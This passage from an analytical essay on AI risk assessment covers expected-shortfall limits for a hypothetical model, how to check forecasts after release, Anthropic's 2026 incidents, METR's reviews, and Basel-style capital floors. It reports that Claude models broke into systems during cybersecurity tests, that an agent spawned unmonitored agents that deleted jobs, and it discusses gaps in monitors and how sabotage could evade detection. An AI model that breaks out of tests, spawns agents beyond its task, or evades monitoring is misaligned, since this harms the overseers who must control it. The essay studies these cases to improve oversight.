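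The developer considers two forms of release. In a general release, everyone gets the same access. In a restricted release, everyone can use Model M for ordinary work, but only vetted users get advanced help with biology or cybersecurity. Suppose all three groups agree that the restriction would cut the probability of a biological attack by 60% and the probability of a cyberattack by 50%.

| Rule | Limit | General release | Restricted release |
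|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | One for each scenario | Pass | Pass |
| 97.5% ES | $300 billion | $240 billion: pass | $149 billion: pass |
| Max-ES | $300 billion | $509 billion: fail | $261 billion: pass |

Max-ES is the only rule that blocks the general release, because it is the only one that uses the pessimists' 1% probability of a biological attack. With that probability, Model M would also fail the separate limit of 0.5%. The rules in the table therefore give different results because of whose probabilities they use, not how they combine the scenarios.

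The separate limits and ES can give different results even when they are based on the same probabilities. If the probability of a biological attack were 0.49% and that of loss of control 0.19%, Model M would pass every separate limit, but its ES would be $385 billion. If the probability of fraud rose to 26% instead, the model would fail one of the separate limits, but its ES would hardly change.

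On these figures, the developer should choose the restricted release. It passes all three rules and lowers the expected loss from $6.2 billion to $3.9 billion, which is below the $5 billion limit considered earlier. A general release would require the developer to dismiss the pessimists without evidence that they are wrong.

Under the restricted release, Max-ES would rise above $300 billion again if there were more than about a 15% chance that the vetting did not work at all. The developer should therefore have outsiders try to get through the vetting with false identities and stolen accounts before it opens access. It should also work on reducing the risk of loss of control, which the restriction does not affect and which now accounts for more than half of the middle group's ES.

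By the same calculation, a general release would be justified later if the pessimists lowered their estimate for a biological attack from 1% to about 0.45% and nothing else changed. The developer can publish that figure now, along with the kinds of laboratory results or new safeguards that the pessimists say would persuade them to lower it.

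## Checking the decision after it is made

If the developer released Model M to everyone and a year passed without a disaster, that would be very weak evidence that the decision was sound. The chance of a biological attack or loss of control during the year was only 0.4% on the middle group's figures. A critic who thought the chance was 4%, and far too high for a release, would also have expected a year without a disaster.

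### How many quiet years it takes

The chance of n quiet years in a row is 0.996ⁿ if the developer is right and 0.96ⁿ if the critic is right. The ratio between them is

(0.996 / 0.96)ⁿ ≈ 1.0375ⁿ

so each quiet year favors the developer's figure by less than 4%. An observer who started with equal confidence in both figures would be 51% confident in the developer's after one quiet year and 59% after ten. Reaching 95% would take 80 years. Developers replace their models within months, so nobody will ever have 80 years of experience with Model M.

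Observing 20 similar models for four years would provide as much evidence as observing one model for 80 years only if the models' risks were equal and independent. Shared causes make independence doubtful, so counting the models together probably provides less evidence than that.

A disaster would be much more informative than a quiet year. It is ten times as likely under the critic's figure of 4% a year as under the developer's 0.4%, so it would move the same observer from even odds to 91% confidence in the critic's figure. It would then take about 63 quiet years to bring the observer back to even odds. Even so, the disaster would not prove that the developer had decided badly, because a risk of 0.4% a year still leads to disaster about once in 250 years.

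A lack of reports can be good evidence that something hasn't happened when it would be hard to miss. METR used this reasoning in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The public had used the model for months, and METR knew of no reports that it had automated any important field. If a model with that ability would have had a 90% chance of producing such a report by then, the lack of reports would cut the odds that Opus 4.6 had the ability by a factor of ten. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also based its confidence partly on weeks of deployment without major incidents. That is weaker evidence, because a model that was good at sabotage would leave few incidents to report.

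### Counting the steps before a disaster

Smaller events happen more often than disasters, so a developer can check its forecasts of them much sooner. The earlier breakdown of Model M's cyberattack scenario contains such forecasts. The table gives the expected number of each event per year if the safeguards stop three-quarters of attackers, as the developer assumed, and if they stop none.

| Event | Without AI | Safeguards work as assumed | Safeguards stop nobody |
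|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Attackers enter an office network | 2 | 3.75 | 9 |
| Attackers reach the control systems | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Blackouts | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| $50 billion disasters | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Suppose power companies report nine office network break-ins in the first year. If break-ins are independent, that count is about 14 times as likely when the safeguards stop nobody as when they work. A year without a $50 billion disaster would be only 6% more likely when the safeguards work than when they stop nobody.

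The developer would still have to find out whether the attackers had used Model M, since a rival's model or a new criminal group could also explain nine break-ins. Nor could the developer learn anything from the count about the last step, in which a blackout grows into a disaster.

This kind of check works only if the developer writes down its forecasts before the release. It can add yes-or-no predictions, such as a 10% chance that an outsider reports a general jailbreak within 90 days. These are easy to score, whereas no rule can score an expected shortfall (ES) forecast without another forecast alongside it. One prediction proves little, but if ten of the first 20 events the developer gave a 10% chance happened, it should distrust its other probabilities too. A good record would be weaker evidence that those probabilities are right, because skill at short-term questions may not carry over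 to catastrophes.

### Near misses

A near miss can expose a weakness before it causes serious harm, but only if someone finds it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests found three incidents but missed a fourth. The search used an AI agent to choose which transcripts to examine, and the agent overlooked a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January.

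Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, but Claude didn't review the other 98%, so the search could have missed an incident without those signs.

The number of near misses on record depends on how hard a developer looks for them. A developer that reports four near misses may be safer than one that reports none. Outsiders can compare their counts only if each developer publishes how many records it searched and how it searched them.

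The four incidents also shared a cause, as they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. They count as roughly one failure when estimating how often Anthropic's test environments fail, but they provide four observations of what Claude does after such a failure.

### Eleven months without biological filters

The clearest published case of a developer correcting an earlier risk rating comes from Anthropic. In May 2025, it began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any conversations in the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

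The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so when a conversation would have triggered a classifier, the event "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic's reviewers saw no alarms, just as they would have if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

Vetting contractors should have been a second layer of protection, but Anthropic had left it to the vendors who employed them. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers covered by the CB-1 threshold, and Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

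After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and most of the rest came from contractors hired to test the model with dangerous requests. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is.

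This makes it unlikely that anyone openly used the gap to plan an attack. It can't rule out someone who spread innocent-looking questions over many conversations or posed as a tester. Anthropic also argued that a model gives significant help with a biological weapon only through repeated use over weeks. Mowshowitz agrees that repeated use is more dangerous but points out that someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

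In August, Anthropic changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February rating was wrong because it relied on a safeguard that did not cover everyone. Anthropic had learned nothing new about what its models could do or how many people wanted such weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main worry was that the gap in the safeguard made other undiscovered gaps more likely, and he thought this was the right concern.

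A gap like this could reverse the decision on Model M. Suppose the 0.3% probability of a biological attack assumes that classifiers stop 75% of attackers. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a route that the classifiers do not cover, they stop only 0.8 × 75% = 60%. The share who get through rises from 25% to 40%, and the probability of an attack rises to

0.3% × 40/25 = 0.48%

Model M's 97.5% ES would rise from $240 billion to $311 billion, above the $300 billion limit, even though the classifiers perform as well as they did in testing. Jailbreak tests would not reveal the problem, because they only measure how often a classifier fails where it is running.

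Other cases in the August report also involve poor monitoring coverage. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened on a channel where it monitored a sample of only 0.2% of the traffic. In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents that nobody was monitoring. Anthropic discovered them only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record that could confirm it.

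In April, contractors obtained a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, so the greater weakness was slow detection. A developer could test its own detection speed by turning off a safeguard in a small, isolated part of its system and timing how long its staff take to notice.

### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

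A developer may overlook its own mistakes, so another way to check a decision is to have someone else repeat the assessment. METR has done this for parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports, though its level of access differed greatly between the two.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, drew on a nonpublic supplement and on correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the review. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not agree that Anthropic had shown this.

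Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that the model did not meet the threshold.

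Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, but one of them never directly answered it again. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR objected, and Anthropic was expected to correct the statement.

METR also criticized the survey's wording, because Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their answers, though it had seen only summaries of those conversations. METR based its own conclusion on its tests of the model and on the months of public use. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating.

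METR reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had a veto but removed nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. This kind of review can find faults in the report's argument, but it can't detect that a classifier is off when the report's writers believe it is running.

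METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including extensive nonpublic data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold, which Anthropic defines partly as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thought AI had sped up its progress but not yet doubled its pace.

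This disagreement may matter more than the low risk rating both organizations share. Anthropic planned to have several protections ready by the time its models reached the threshold, including full logs of its important AI development work. In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to finishing them. If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic was late in putting these protections in place.

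Greater access also made METR's work harder for others to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe which evidence was missing. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but readers now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, and METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

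Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report came out. Mowshowitz thought it should request one next time.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

An outside assessment makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies act on these assessments. It covered 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classified 211 of the 1,120 findings in those reports as unfavorable results about a particular model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard.

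The researchers judged that 179 of the 211 findings involved significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those, or 86%. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate how many warnings companies ignored, because a response counted only if the company publicly described a specific step, such as a new safeguard, and credited the outside finding. A company that quietly fixed a flaw was counted the same as one that did nothing. Outside evaluators can also have effects before they publish anything, as when Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR. But if companies are quietly fixing most of these problems, they could easily say so, and a regulator could require a public reply to each serious finding within a fixed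 time.

### When banks rated the same portfolios

METR's reviews can't show whether Anthropic is more optimistic about risk than its competitors, because each company assesses different AI models. Bank regulators had a similar problem. Many large banks calculate their own risk, and a bank that reports a low figure might hold safe assets or use a risk model that underestimates risk.

The Basel Committee separated these explanations by asking 15 large banks to calculate the capital they would need for the same hypothetical trading portfolios. In the results, published in January 2013, the capital for one diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of the difference came from adjustments that national supervisors had imposed, but much of it came from the banks' own modeling choices.

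In July 2013, the Committee published a similar exercise on lending, in which 32 banks rated many of the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. A bank with a 10% capital ratio might have reported anything from 8% to 12% using another bank's estimates, though most banks fell within one percentage point of the 10% benchmark. The Committee suspected that the banks disagreed partly because such borrowers rarely default, which leaves little data for estimating their risk.

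In December 2017, the Committee responded to such differences with an *output floor*, which limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models. The bank must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with regulators' standard formula, and the figure it uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the result. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. The Committee's timetable phases the floor in until 2028.

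The floor limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, but its reliability depends on the standard formula. It can also penalize a bank whose assets are unusually safe. Once a bank is at the floor, making its loans safer in ways the formula doesn't measure won't reduce its capital requirement.

### A common test for AI developers

AI developers could try a similar exercise. A regulator would give each developer the same file on a fictional model, including its test scores, safeguards and planned release, and ask it to estimate the probability and loss in each scenario. If one developer put the chance of a biological attack at 0.05% and another at 1%, the difference would come from how they assessed the model. They could then compare their assumptions step by step, as the expert groups did for Model M.

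The exercise would also force developers to state their conclusions in a comparable form. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that plans to audit AI companies are premature, because the companies do not make standardized claims that anyone could verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. A common file would not supply those methods, but it would show how much the answer depends on who gives it. The answers would probably vary by far more than the banks' factor of two and a half, given the 400-fold range of probabilities that Anthropic cited for new biological weapons.

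In principle, a bank has to run the same risk model on the test portfolio as on its real assets, but an AI developer that relies on judgment could be stricter with the fictional model than with its own. To make this harder, the regulator could base some files on real models, including the developer's own, with the names removed. Agreement among developers would not prove that their answers were right, either. They might all underestimate the same danger, just as experts shared the belief that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were safe.

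A floor would address the incentive to be optimistic more directly. Suppose a regulator's standard table gave each of Model M's scenarios twice the probability that its developer estimated. The 97.5% ES under the table would be $435 billion, so with Basel's percentage, the developer could not use a figure below

0.725 × 435 ≈ $315 billion

The general release would then exceed the $300 billion limit, although the developer's estimate is $240 billion. If the table included full credit for vetting users, the restricted release would have a floor of about $215 billion and would still pass.

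Writing the table is the hard part because the probabilities for AI would come from the same disputed judgments that the developer's probabilities rely on, whereas regulators can base a standard formula for loans on decades of defaults. Regulators could start with cyberattacks and fraud, where they have past cases to count, and revise the numbers every year. To avoid discouraging better safeguards, the table should lower a scenario's probability for each safeguard that outsiders have tested. Those tests should check that the safeguard runs on all the traffic it is supposed to cover.
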